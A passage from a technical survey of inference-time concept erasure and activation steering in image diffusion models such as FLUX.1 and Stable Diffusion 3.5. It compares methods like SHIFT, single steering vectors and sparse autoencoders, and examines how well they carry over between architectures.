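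Whether the learned map does better than a plain shift depends on the task. On Gemma 2, a small language model, the map reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56%, and a shift by the difference of means reduced it to 0.54%. For making the model write about a given topic, the map worked best at a strength of 1, as the theory predicts, whereas the shift had to be about 2.5 times its normal size. The map might therefore add little for an operator with time to tune the strength for each concept, but it is more useful to someone who has to handle many concepts without tuning each one.

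Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says that there isn't one. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to correct this in distilled SDXL and FLUX.1 [schnell]. They fitted maps on 2,048 captions with and without added phrases about a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, then tested them on captions that explicitly ruled these animals out. AcT removed the animals more effectively than an adapted version of the truthfulness method, which had to be so strong that it also removed the rest of the picture. This task differs slightly from concept erasure because a user who writes "without a pink elephant" wants the same result as the operator, whereas concept erasure has to work when the user asks for the elephant.

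Images also fit the theory less well than text does. AcT learns its maps from averages over all the patches of an image but applies them to individual patches, which vary far more than the averages. A picture of one elephant has a few patches with very high values and many with ordinary ones, and a single straight line can't describe both groups well. CASteer's directions come from the same kind of average, but its rule bases how far it moves each patch on that patch's own values.

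## How is steering done inside a diffusion transformer?

CASteer steers the outputs of a U-Net's cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't have. According to *EraseAnything++*, erasure methods designed for those layers remove a concept only partially when adapted to models without them. Two methods from 2026 instead steer the prompt's tokens as they pass through the transformer: SHIFT, which Konovalova and colleagues posted in April, and a simpler method that Li and colleagues wrote up for the ACM Multimedia conference.

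### Joint attention hides the text's contribution

The output of a cross-attention layer contains only what an image position has taken from the prompt. In a multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), each image token attends to the other image tokens and to the text tokens in a single operation. Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, write the result for the image tokens as a sum:

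A_II·V_I + A_IT·V_T

V_I and V_T are the values of the image and text tokens. A_II holds the attention weights from image tokens to image tokens, and A_IT holds those from image tokens to text tokens. The second term corresponds to the output of cross-attention, and Shin and colleagues found that it plays a similar role. But the fast attention routines normally used return only the sum, so a developer who needs the second term by itself has to compute the attention weights explicitly, which is slower. In Shin and colleagues' timings, this increased the time per image from 24.7 to 60.5 seconds on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 27.8 to 36.8 seconds on FLUX.1 [dev].

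The obstacle is joint attention and not the transformer as such. PixArt-α, an earlier text-to-image transformer, kept ordinary cross-attention.

Researchers have also intervened in other places. Rodríguez and colleagues applied activation transport after FLUX.1 [schnell]'s normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other operations. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) used the same layers to add cyberpunk and steampunk styles. Both 2026 erasure methods act on the text stream, the sequence of activations that belong to the text tokens. In FLUX.1, this stream has only 512 tokens, far fewer than the image stream. Li and colleagues argue that the image tokens are so redundant that it is hard to tell which ones carry the concept.

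### Why SHIFT steers a block's output

Each transformer block takes in the text stream X, computes an update F(X), and outputs X + F(X). The closest equivalent of CASteer would steer the update that comes from attention. Konovalova and colleagues tried this first and then worked out why it does not work well enough.

Let X⁺ be the text stream for a prompt with the concept and X⁻ the stream for the same prompt without it. Suppose that steering the update works perfectly and turns F(X⁺) into F(X⁻). The block then outputs

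X⁺ + F(X⁻)

but without the concept it would have output X⁻ + F(X⁻). The difference is X⁺ − X⁻. The concept was already in the block's input, and the input bypasses the update. If the software instead subtracts the difference between the two complete outputs, the result is

X⁺ + F(X⁺) − [X⁺ + F(X⁺) − X⁻ − F(X⁻)] = X⁻ + F(X⁻)

and nothing is left over. In numbers, suppose that the input has a component of 5 along some direction with the concept and 2 without it, and that the block adds 3 with the concept and 1 without. The outputs are 8 and 3. Correcting the update gives 5 + 1 = 6, which is too high by exactly the 3 that separated the inputs. Subtracting the difference of the outputs gives 8 − 5 = 3.

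CASteer also steers updates. In a U-Net, steering the cross-attention updates can keep most of the concept out of the image stream, because that stream starts as noise and receives the prompt only through cross-attention. But the text stream of an MM-DiT starts as the encoded prompt, so X⁺ and X⁻ already differ before the first block.

The derivation shows where to intervene but not how far to move the activation. If the first block's output is fully corrected, the second block starts from a concept-free input, and subtracting the second block's full difference would overshoot. SHIFT therefore keeps only the direction of each difference and sets the intervention strength separately. The derivation also covers only the text stream. By the time SHIFT corrects the first block's output, the image tokens have already attended to the uncorrected text in that block.

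The experiments support the derivation fairly well. On the I2P prompts, the unmodified FLUX.1 [dev] produces 605 detections of exposed body parts. Steering the attention update reduced this to 215, and steering the block's output reduced it to 79. Steering the output also gave a slightly better FID on COCO captions, at 37.30 instead of 38.50, but its CLIP score was worse, at 29.70 instead of 30.69, so the stronger erasure somewhat weakened the match between images and captions.

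### The vectors

SHIFT computes its vectors from pairs of prompts such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". After each of the 19 double-stream blocks, it averages the difference between the two text streams over all pairs, separately for each token position j:

vⱼ = mean(Xⱼ⁺ − Xⱼ⁻) / ‖mean(Xⱼ⁺ − Xⱼ⁻)‖

Konovalova and colleagues' method does not steer the 38 single-stream blocks. What they call a single steering vector is a set of 9,728 vectors (19 × 512) with 3,072 numbers each, which take up 57 MB in total.

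Separate vectors for each position seem to work better than one vector averaged over all positions. In a test with the attention-based version, separate vectors reduced the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9, while the averaged vector reduced it only to 22.8. The reason isn't obvious, since the word "Snoopy" can appear anywhere in a prompt. Padding is a likely reason, because short prompts fill only a few of the 512 positions, and an average over all of them would mix the words with many more empty tokens.

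The concept also reaches FLUX.1 through the pooled prompt vector, so SHIFT steers that vector too, along a separate direction. Steering the pooled vector alone lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 28.3 to 26.4. Konovalova and colleagues report that steering the text stream alone isn't enough either.

Preparing SHIFT for one concept takes 8.3 minutes with 20 prompt pairs and 15.8 minutes with 135. Konovalova and colleagues report that EraseAnything, a fine-tuning method designed for FLUX.1, takes 48 minutes per concept.

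### Two gates

For each token, SHIFT replaces the activation x with x − αv and then rescales the result to the original length of x. The strength α is a product of three numbers:

α = γ · c · η

The base strength γ is a constant, 225 in the main setting for FLUX.1 [schnell]. The number c is the cosine similarity between the pooled CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. The upper limit was set because very strong steering produced images that no longer followed the prompt. When the target was nudity, for example, the person could disappear along with it.

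The number η comes from a linear classifier (a support vector machine) trained for each block on the same prompt pairs. If the classifier gives a probability p that the concept is present, then

η = p / (1 − p)

up to a maximum of 20. A probability of 0.5 gives 1, 0.9 gives 9, and 0.1 gives about 0.11. The classifier can therefore increase the strength as well as reduce it. This explains an otherwise puzzling result with the attention-based version, in which adding the classifier at the same base strength lowered the number of nudity detections from 230 to 122. FID also improved, from 71.09 to 68.72. (The revised paper sets these two values beside 31.63 for the unmodified model. That figure comes from 5,000 captions, and the earlier version's 66.81, from 1,000 captions, is evidently the right comparison.)

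The first gate opens fully far more often for a named character than for nudity. It is fully open on every Snoopy prompt, while on prompts for five other subjects it is fully closed 47% of the time and fully open only 1.5% of the time. For nudity, it is fully open on only 4.2% of the I2P prompts, and the median value of c is 0.038. That median gives a strength of about 8.6 when η is 1, compared with about 34 when the gate is fully open.

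A gate based on the concept's name can do more than filter keywords, because CLIP evidently recognises many prompts that imply nudity, though less well than those that name it. Only one of the 4,703 I2P prompts contains the word "nudity", and only 72 refer to nudity explicitly in any form. An attention-based version of SHIFT reduced nudity detections on FLUX.1 [dev] by about 90% on those 72 prompts and by about 73% on the rest.

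The gates also reduce the harm to ordinary images. On FLUX.1 [schnell], steering at a constant strength of 25 left 112 detections and raised FID by 0.53, from 31.63 to 32.16. With the gates, SHIFT left 105 detections and raised FID by 0.28.

### One set of vectors for every step

CASteer computes a new direction for each denoising step. SHIFT computes its vectors at the first step and reuses them at every later step, so each training prompt needs only one pass through the network. The table shows the results of erasing Snoopy from FLUX.1 [schnell], a four-step model, when Konovalova and colleagues varied the blocks and steps. The last column shows how much the erasure changed pictures of Mickey Mouse.

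| Blocks steered | Steps steered | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.0 | – |
| 0–6 | All | 21.7 | 43.4 |
| 6–12 | All | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| 12–18 | All | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| All 19 | First two | 18.8 | 51.4 |
| All 19 | Last two | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| All 19 | All | 18.7 | 51.7 |
| All 19 | All, with separate vectors for each step | 18.7 | 51.6 |

Using a separate vector for each step works no better than reusing the one from the first step, apparently because the text matters mainly in the early steps and steering has little effect later. Konovalova and colleagues found that the concept's direction does drift between steps, with the weakest match to the first step always at the third or fourth. But they cite an analysis by Mazur and colleagues, who traced which features drive the output of FLUX.1 [schnell] and found that the text stream's share falls from 89.9%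 at the first step to 5.4% at the last.

The choice of blocks matters in the same way as the timing of steering. Steering the first seven blocks has most of the effect, and it also changes Mickey the most.

### What SHIFT removes

On FLUX.1 [schnell], SHIFT reduced nudity detections on I2P from 612 to 105. The best weight-editing method in the comparison left 342. Steering at a higher constant strength of 35, without the gates, left only 52 but lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 31.59 to 30.84. The count is a rough measure of nudity, since 412 of the original 612 detections belong to a group that includes bare feet, armpits and bellies as well as buttocks.

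To block all seven I2P categories at once, SHIFT uses seven sets of vectors, each with its own gates, and adds up the shifts. This lowered the share of images flagged as inappropriate by either Q16 or NudeNet from 40.63% to 14.04%. On FLUX.1 [dev], with vectors computed on [schnell], the share fell from 38.42% to 15.37%, compared with 29.19% for EraseAnything. Steering again made everyday images fit their captions less well, lowering the CLIP score on COCO from 30.91 to 28.58.

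The seven categories have separate gates, but Konovalova and colleagues compared the directions of six of them and found an average cosine similarity of 0.886. The combined shift therefore lies mostly along one general direction for unsafe content. This overlap probably helps when a prompt falls into several categories. On the 379 prompts that do, the share of images flagged by Q16 fell from 27.44% to 4.22%. But the overlap would make it hard for an operator to block, for example, sexual content while still allowing violent scenes for a war game.

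A named character is easier to erase. Over nine random seeds, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.01 to 14.38, while the scores for Mickey, SpongeBob, Pikachu, a dog and a legislator fell by at most 1.26. These small drops mean that the other pictures still fit their prompts, but they could differ from the originals. In the block-and-step experiment, erasing Snoopy gave pictures of a legislator an FID of 40.5 relative to the originals.

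Styles need a stricter gate, because the embedding of one artist's style resembles those of many others. SHIFT does not steer when the similarity to the erased style is below 0.2. With GPT-4o as the judge, erasing Van Gogh from FLUX.1 [schnell] reduced the share of images in his style from 80% to 20%. For four other painters, the share of images that matched the painter's style fell from 84.6% to 81.3%. UCE erased Van Gogh almost as well but lowered the share for the other painters to 75.4%. The illustrator Kelly McKernan's style was harder to remove. SHIFT reduced the share of images in which it was recognisable from 88% to 30%, and UCE reduced it to 62%.

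SHIFT is much weaker on small objects. Two annotators, who did not know which images were steered, still saw glasses in 52.2% of images of people at the highest strength, compared with 93.2% without steering. Averaged over glasses, hats and smiles, the target remained in 79.5% of images at a strength of 10, 72.1% at 20 and 49.1% at 30. Stronger steering also changed the rest of the picture considerably. Outside the target region, LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference, rose from 0.273 at the lowest strength to 0.535 at the highest.

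Steering the text stream probably explains much of this. CASteer measures the concept in each image patch and shifts that patch accordingly. A text token has no fixed place in the picture, so a shift in the text stream can affect every patch that attends to it. Removing glasses this way amounts to prompting for a picture without them, and the generator may well produce a different person.

### A single vector for eight blocks

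Li and colleagues steer the text stream with one vector for each concept. To choose where to build it, they added random noise to the output of one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 blocks. Noise in an early block made the image unrecognisable. Noise in a middle block changed the subject, such as Taylor Swift's face or the swirls of a starry sky, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. In attention maps, the words "Taylor Swift" were linked to her face only in the middle blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that early blocks set the layout, middle blocks the subject and late blocks the details.

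This evidence consists of a few example images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *TexTailor*, using 633 prompts on FLUX.1 [dev] and the 38-block Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Setting a single block's text input to zero did the most damage in about the first 20 blocks and little in the late ones, which supports leaving the late blocks alone. But removing a whole block did the least damage when it was a middle one, so the middle blocks may be less important than the noise test suggests. The noise and removal tests aren't equivalent, because noise corrupts everything the later blocks receive, whereas removing a block passes its input on unchanged.

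To build the vector, Li and colleagues pair a prompt for the target with one for a chosen replacement, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman". Halfway through the denoising, they take the output of block 10 and add up the activations of only those text tokens that differ between the two prompts. Let x⁻ be this sum for the target and x⁺ the sum for the replacement. (The signs are the reverse of SHIFT's, because here the plus marks what the operator wants.) The vector is

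v = l · mean(x⁺ − x⁻) / ‖mean(x⁺ − x⁻)‖

where the strength l is 70 for celebrities and 40 for styles. The software adds v to every text token after each of blocks 3 to 10, at every denoising step.

The choice of block 10 mattered less for celebrities than the theory implies. A celebrity detector recognised the erased person in 2.0% of images with a vector from block 10, 2.5% with vectors from late blocks and 0.2% with vectors from early blocks. Vectors from late blocks did much worse on styles, so only the style results fit Li and colleagues' claim that these vectors have a negligible effect. For celebrities, the advantage of block 10 was in how the images looked, with a score of 5.52 from an automatic predictor of visual appeal, compared with 5.05 for vectors from early blocks.

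Where the software adds the vector matters much more. The first column of scores is the fraction of images in which the detector recognised the celebrity. The second compares each image's texture with that of the original image, which scores 1 by definition.

| Blocks that receive the vector | Celebrity | Style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 1 |
| One early block | 0.395 | 0.252 |
| One middle block | 0.625 | 0.541 |
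| One late block | 0.686 | 0.882 |
| Several early blocks | 0.322 | 0.115 |
| Several middle blocks | 0.547 | 0.351 |
| Several late blocks | 0.647 | 0.540 |
| Blocks 3 to 10 | 0.020 | 0.137 |

Steering a single block fails to erase celebrities, whichever block is chosen, and in the middle and late blocks the detection rate is slightly higher than with no steering. Steering several early blocks removes the style most thoroughly but distorts the picture, and its predicted appeal falls from 6.62 to 5.01.

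Part of the advantage of blocks 3 to 10 may come from a larger total shift. Each block adds its update to its input, so a vector added after block 3 is still in the text stream after block 10, along with the seven added since. Unless Li and colleagues raised the strength for the single-block tests, those tests applied about an eighth of the total shift. They show that a small shift at one block isn't enough, but a larger shift at one early block might work better than the single-block results in the table.

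### Results by type of concept

Li and colleagues tested five celebrities, five artists' styles and nudity, using 100 prompts that GPT-4o wrote for each. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and method | Celebrities | Styles | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unmodified | 0.602 | 1 | 0.739 |
| Negative prompting | 0.034 | 0.180 | 0.296 |
| TraSCE | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.460 |
| Single vector | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.220 |
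| FLUX.1 [dev], unmodified | 0.613 | 1 | 0.359 |
| Negative prompting | 0.532 | 0.217 | 0.364 |
| UCE | 0.117 | 0.209 | 0.167 |
| ESD | 0.059 | 0.220 | 0.239 |
| CA | 0.192 | 0.362 | 0.044 |
| Single vector | 0.014 | 0.192 | 0.023 |

The single vector has the best score in every column on both models, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the margin is small. Negative prompting already removes the celebrities there, and the vector still leaves nudity at 0.220. The vector is much more useful on FLUX.1, where negative prompting barely works for celebrities or nudity, probably because the distilled model has guidance built in.

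The style scores are the weakest evidence, because any change in texture lowers them, even if a viewer would still recognise Monet. A damaged picture would also count as a successful erasure.

The weight-editing scores may also understate what such methods can do. According to *GEM* (2026), FLUX.1 lacks the cross-attention matrices that UCE normally edits, so the paper applies UCE to the layers that feed the encoded prompt into the transformer. *GEM* leaves UCE out of its Stable Diffusion 3 comparison because that model merges its T5 and CLIP embeddings before the layer that UCE would edit. It also reports that the choice of which parameters to train with ESD, and with what settings, is less well established on the newer models. This may be why ESD's results on FLUX.1 [dev] vary. It removed nearly all the celebrities in Li and colleagues' test, but lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from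 27.43 to 26.77 in Konovalova and colleagues' test.

### The two methods side by side

Both groups steer the text stream in several consecutive blocks and reuse the same vectors at every step, but they justify the reuse differently. Li and colleagues argue that rectified flow follows a straight path from noise to image, so a direction measured at any intermediate step should hold throughout. However, it is the latent that follows the straight path. The activations inside the network need not, and the drift that Konovalova and colleagues measured in FLUX.1 [schnell] suggests that they don't. Li and colleagues' results also fit the other explanation, that the early steps matter most, because vectors built early in denoising left the celebrity recognisable in only 0.1% of images.

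Li and colleagues use one vector where SHIFT uses 9,728. They erased slightly less when they used a separate vector for each block, so the direction evidently changes little from block to block. SHIFT did much worse with a vector averaged over all token positions, but Li and colleagues use only the tokens that differ between the two prompts. Selecting tokens this way in SHIFT might make its vectors far smaller.

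Li and colleagues' method lets the operator choose what replaces the concept, as CA does with its anchor concept. They turned Monet's style into pixel art, photorealism or monochrome by changing the second prompt of each pair. SHIFT subtracts the concept, and the generator fills the gap based on the rest of the prompt.

In return, SHIFT has gates, which the single-vector method lacks. Li and colleagues add the vector that points from Taylor Swift to an unnamed woman whatever the prompt, even if it asks for a bus. One vector does modest harm to everyday images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, FID rises from 17.85 to 18.34, and the CLIP score falls from 0.329 to 0.305. (Most of the other papers multiply the CLIP score by 100.) But a company protecting 50 celebrities would need to add 50 such vectors to every prompt, and their effects would accumulate. With SHIFT, most of the 50 gates should stay closed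 on any one prompt, although Konovalova and colleagues have tested only seven concepts at once.

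## How much carries over from one architecture to another?

Developers of erasure methods like to call them model-agnostic or architecture-agnostic. Kim and Ghadiyaram used the first term for a method that needed a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each generator's text encoder. An operator who has just moved from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1 needs something more precise, because the claim can mean any of four things:

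- The recipe carries over if repeating the whole procedure on the new generator gives a working erasure.
- The place to intervene carries over if the new generator has an equivalent of the layers that the method changes.
- The SAE or steering vector carries over if it works on the new generator without retraining or recomputation.
- The settings carry over if the operator can keep the same intervention strength, thresholds and choice of layers.

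### Repeating the recipe for steering vectors

Wu and colleagues tested RASteer on three more versions of Stable Diffusion, recomputing all the vectors for each. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased concept, as a percentage. The last column gives the FID between Hokusai-style pictures from the unmodified generator and those generated after Van Gogh's style was erased.

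| Generator | SAeUron, Snoopy | RASteer, Snoopy | RASteer, Van Gogh | Change to Hokusai (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 72.5 | 10.8 | 32.9 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.5 | 12.1 | 39.6 | 87 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 243 |
| SDXL | – | 18.3 | 3.3 | 85 |

RASteer erases both concepts on all four generators, though Snoopy gets harder to remove on the newer ones. CASteer also works on the first three, leaving Snoopy recognisable in 30% to 45% of images. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, erasing Van Gogh changed Picasso, Rembrandt and Hokusai slightly more with RASteer than with CASteer, although the correction is meant to protect them. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that RASteer's balance between erasure and preservation transfers to every generator is therefore overstated for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

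All four generators have U-Nets, and Wu and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Gaintseva and colleagues had already erased nudity with CASteer on SANA, a transformer that receives the prompt through cross-attention. For the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), the best evidence that a method can be repeated on another model comes from SHIFT. Konovalova and colleagues developed it on FLUX.1 and then applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5, where nudity detections on I2P fell from 267 to 29 and the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 29.19 to 18.80. SHIFT erased Snoopy less completely there than on FLUX.1 [schnell], but it also changed other subjects much less. Pictures of a legislator had an FID of 1.6 relative to the originals, compared with 57 on FLUX.1 [schnell], and the other four subjects showed the same pattern. Konovalova and colleagues don't explain the difference.

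Weight editing doesn't give consistent results either. On SDXL, one variant of ESD erased Rembrandt's style completely and left Picasso's recognisable in 0.4% of images, but another variant left Rembrandt's recognisable in 90.8%.

Some inference-time methods also apply to video. Yoon and colleagues presented SAFREE, which acts on the prompt's embedding, as a safeguard for both image and video generators.

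### Repeating the recipe for autoencoders

Erasure with SAEs has worked much less well outside the generator Cywiński and Deja designed it for. Cassano and colleagues tried to erase the UnlearnCanvas objects with an SAE that Surkov and colleagues had trained on SDXL Turbo for image editing. Unlearning accuracy (UA) was 13.92%, compared with 78% to 95% for three SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The classifier failed to recognise the target 13.92% of the time, but it also failed to recognise 14.45% of the objects that should have stayed (in-domain retain accuracy, or IRA, was 85.55%). This suggests that the intervention had practically no effect on whether the target appeared.

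The comparison is uneven, because SDXL Turbo, unlike the other generators, was not fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas images. But the classifier still recognises 85% of the remaining objects, so UA would surely have been higher if the target had disappeared. A badly chosen strength doesn't explain the result well either, since Cassano and colleagues searched nine multipliers for each object. They also replaced every patch where the concept's features were active with another patch from the same image's activations, which involves no multiplier, and UA rose only to 14.41%. Either the selected features miss much of the object, or the block they come from doesn't determine which object appears. Cassano and colleagues note that Surkov and colleagues also had trouble deleting objects with these SAEs.

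SAeUron's result on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the table above is nearly as bad, with Snoopy recognisable in 97.5% of images. The settings may well explain this result, because Wu and colleagues ran every baseline with its default settings, and SAeUron needed very different multipliers for different objects even on its original generator.

### Autoencoders inside diffusion transformers

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the image tokens of FLUX.1 [schnell]. They tried four layers but worked mainly on layer 18 (counting from zero), the last of the 19 double-stream blocks, because about half of the model's parameters come before it. They trained each SAE on 30 million tokens from 256 × 256-pixel images generated in a single step.

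Their first attempts left more than 99% of the features dead, and the auxiliary loss that SAeUron uses to revive dead features made no difference. Fewer than 1,000 features remained in use, yet the SAEs still explained over 60% of the variance. The features died because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction loss squares errors, so a direction with 100 times the spread of another counts 10,000 times as much, and learning the remaining directions does little to reduce the loss.

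The solution was to rescale the activations before training:

x′ = (Wx − m) / s

The rows of W are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The vectors m and s hold the mean and standard deviation along each direction, and the division is elementwise. This step gives every direction the same spread, and with it fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Standardising the activations without rotating them first worked about as well. So the SAE recipe carries over to FLUX.1, but the data needs careful preparation.

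The resulting features look useful. Shabalin and colleagues showed a language model the images that activated a feature most strongly, had it describe what they had in common, and then had it judge whether other images fitted the description. SAE features did better on this test than the network's own neurons, and many stood for concrete things such as hats and faces.

Steering with these features was less successful. Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's decoder column to the activations in one area of the image. A feature for anime style changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". They steered only the first five of seven steps because steering all seven caused visible artefacts. This may be partly because the SAEs were trained only on pure noise, the input to the first step. Subtracting a feature sometimes worked, but it removed only small details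 and required much more complex prompts.

The results from Shabalin and colleagues aren't a fair test of SAeUron on FLUX.1, because they did not use SAeUron's gate or rank the features separately for each timestep, and they give examples instead of an erasure score. The examples do show that removing an interpretable feature does not necessarily erase the concept.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on transformers more systematically. They trained 150, one for each combination of two one-step generators (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers, three types of SAE and five ways to prepare the input. One SAE used only 1.5% of its features, yet reconstructed its layer almost perfectly, explaining 99.97% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE contains a feature for a given concept.

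D-Scope finds a feature for "red dress" by matching features to the text, whereas SAeUron compares activations with and without the concept. For each feature, D-Scope collects the 64 image patches that activate it most strongly, at most one per image. A separate model that embeds images and text in the same space turns the patches into vectors, and D-Scope averages these with more weight on the strongest activations. It then picks the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of the text query. Subtracting the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search helps avoid features that respond to dresses of any colour.

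The intervention adds the chosen feature's direction u, scaled to length one, to the activation h of every image token in the target region:

h′ = h + ρ · R(t) · u

R(t) is the typical length of the generator's activations at step t, so ρ sets the size of the shift as a fraction of that length. A separate segmentation model finds the region to edit. Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits, such as making a table wooden, and measured how much better the region matched the query afterwards. They compared single SAE features with a dense steering direction, which came from the difference between the original image's activations and those of an image that already had the desired change. Averaged over 15 SAEs, a single feature achieved 79% of the dense direction's gain on SANA-Sprint and 69% on Nitro-1-PixArt.

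Even the best type of SAE depended on the generator. TopK, the type SAeUron uses, did about as well as the best alternative on SANA-Sprint, but its gains were about 16% lower on Nitro-1-PixArt.

This benchmark measures editing, and changing a table's material is easier than preventing a table from appearing when the prompt asks for one. Xu and colleagues also chose the best strength for each edit after seeing the scores. They report that individual features from the same SAEs can suppress styles and detect nudity. As related work, they cite *TIDE* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), which accounts for the timestep when training SAEs on diffusion transformers.

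### Finding an equivalent place

SANA has an equivalent place for CASteer to intervene but an MM-DiT does not, so CASteer depends more on how the prompt enters the network than on whether the denoiser is a U-Net or a transformer.

Konovalova and colleagues argue that intervening on a block's output carries over between architectures better than intervening on its attention layer, because nearly all transformers pass a running activation from block to block, while the operations inside the blocks vary. SHIFT's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 support this, as do other groups' choices. Li and colleagues steer block outputs in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and both SAE studies on transformers collect activations there. But the two groups that steer for erasure act on text tokens, whereas the SAEs work on image tokens, so the two approaches may change different information even at the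 same place in the network.

Some blocks are also less suitable than others. In FLUX.1, the last double-stream block differs from the earlier ones. Shabalin and colleagues found that the norm of the text activations rises sharply there. Konovalova and colleagues found that their steering directions for nudity at this block contain a component unrelated to the concept. Their classifiers also detect concepts less reliably there. For hate, the probability that a classifier ranks an activation with the concept above one without it falls from 0.985 at the second-last block to 0.794 at the last.

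Wu and colleagues steer every layer so that they don't have to select layers for each architecture. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, leaving out one group of layers would have erased Snoopy and Van Gogh just as well and changed the retained concepts less, with an FID of 62 instead of 71 for the characters. The extra change is small enough to accept in return for not having to repeat the search on every generator.

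Choosing among blocks is harder to avoid with SAeUron, because each additional block requires another SAE. The SDXL Turbo result suggests that anyone moving to another generator should repeat Cywiński and Deja's search for the right blocks rather than pick one because its features are interpretable.

### Reusing vectors and autoencoders

Konovalova and colleagues tested whether vectors computed on FLUX.1 [schnell] also work on FLUX.1 [dev]:

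| Test on FLUX.1 [dev] | Unmodified | [dev]'s own vectors | [schnell]'s vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections, with SHIFT's gates | 605 | 152 | 156 |
| Nudity detections, at a constant strength of 30 | 605 | 79 | 83 |
| Nudity detections, steering the attention update | 605 | 215 | 152 |
| CLIP score for Snoopy | 27.43 | 16.42 | 17.01 |
| Images in Van Gogh's style (%) | 68.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
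| Images in Kelly McKernan's style (%) | 88.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 |

The borrowed vectors do about as well as [dev]'s own in most rows. They leave twice as many images in Van Gogh's style, but do much better when the software steers the attention update. There is no obvious reason why vectors from another model should be better, so small differences here may not mean much. Konovalova and colleagues say that reuse works equally well when SHIFT blocks seven unsafe categories at once, but their table gives scores only for the borrowed vectors.

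The two sets of vectors are far from identical. For nudity, their average cosine similarity over the 19 blocks is 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. This still indicates a strong relationship, because two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. At this angle, a step of length one along [schnell]'s direction moves the activation 0.71 along [dev]'s direction and 0.71 at right angles to it. The perpendicular part seems to do little harm, since at a constant strength of 30, FID on everyday captions was 37.0 with [schnell]'s vectors and 37.3 with [dev]'s own.

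This is an easy case, however, because the two models have the same blocks, activation size and text encoders. Konovalova and colleagues call [dev] non-distilled, but Shabalin and colleagues point out that it is distilled too. Its distillation builds in guidance, while [schnell]'s reduces the number of steps. Distillation usually starts from the parent model's weights and adjusts them, so it tends to leave a concept in roughly the same direction.

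Separately trained models have no such connection. If someone swaps the first two dimensions of a trained generator's activations throughout the network and rearranges the weights to match, the generator will draw exactly the same pictures, but a steering direction of (1, 0) has to become (0, 1). Training from a different random start can rearrange the dimensions in much more complicated ways. If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, one can't add the old vector to the new activation at all.

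Reusing SHIFT's vectors would also save little time. Computing them needs only the first denoising step, which takes 0.57 seconds per prompt on [dev] and 0.55 on [schnell], so the operator might as well compute new ones. Reusing an SAE would save much more time.

Xu and colleagues applied SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint to SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled. On average, a single feature achieved 82% of the gain from the dense direction, slightly more than the 79% on SANA-Sprint. On both generators, the changes outside the target region were about 9% larger than with the dense direction. Reuse evidently works here, but without an SAE trained on SANA for comparison, it is unclear how much better one would perform.

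Their test also doesn't show whether the encoder transfers, which SAeUron requires. D-Scope adds a decoder column within a region chosen by the segmentation model, whereas SAeUron needs the encoder to find the concept while the image forms. An encoder trained on one generator's activations might miss the concept in another's, even if the decoder directions still work.

Both successful transfers were between closely related models. Transfer is even easier for the SAE that Kamenetsky and colleagues trained on T5, because T5 produces the same activations for a given prompt regardless of which generator uses them. None of these tests involved transferring a vector or an SAE between two separately trained denoisers.

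Testing transfer across the many fine-tuned versions of a popular generator would be more useful. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 were both trained further from the same earlier checkpoint, so vectors from one might well work on the other, but Wu and colleagues recomputed them. For SAEs, Shabalin and colleagues suggest looking for features that FLUX.1 [schnell] and [dev] share by training crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the activations of two models, but they leave this to future work.

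### Keeping the settings

Even closely related generators respond differently to the same settings. With a base strength of 250, SHIFT leaves 105 of 612 nudity detections on FLUX.1 [schnell] but 156 of 605 on [dev]. Raising the strength to 280 on [dev] reduces the count to 126 without worsening FID further.

Konovalova and colleagues changed all the main values between FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the base strength is 50 instead of 250, the gate based on the concept's name is capped at 0.3 instead of 0.15, and the strength for the pooled vector is 5 instead of 6. With that gate fully open and the classifier undecided, the shift has a length of 15, compared with about 38 on FLUX.1. These lengths aren't directly comparable, since one model's activations may be longer than the other's. D-Scope's rule, which expresses the shift as a fraction of the typical activation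 length, would at least put both on the same scale.

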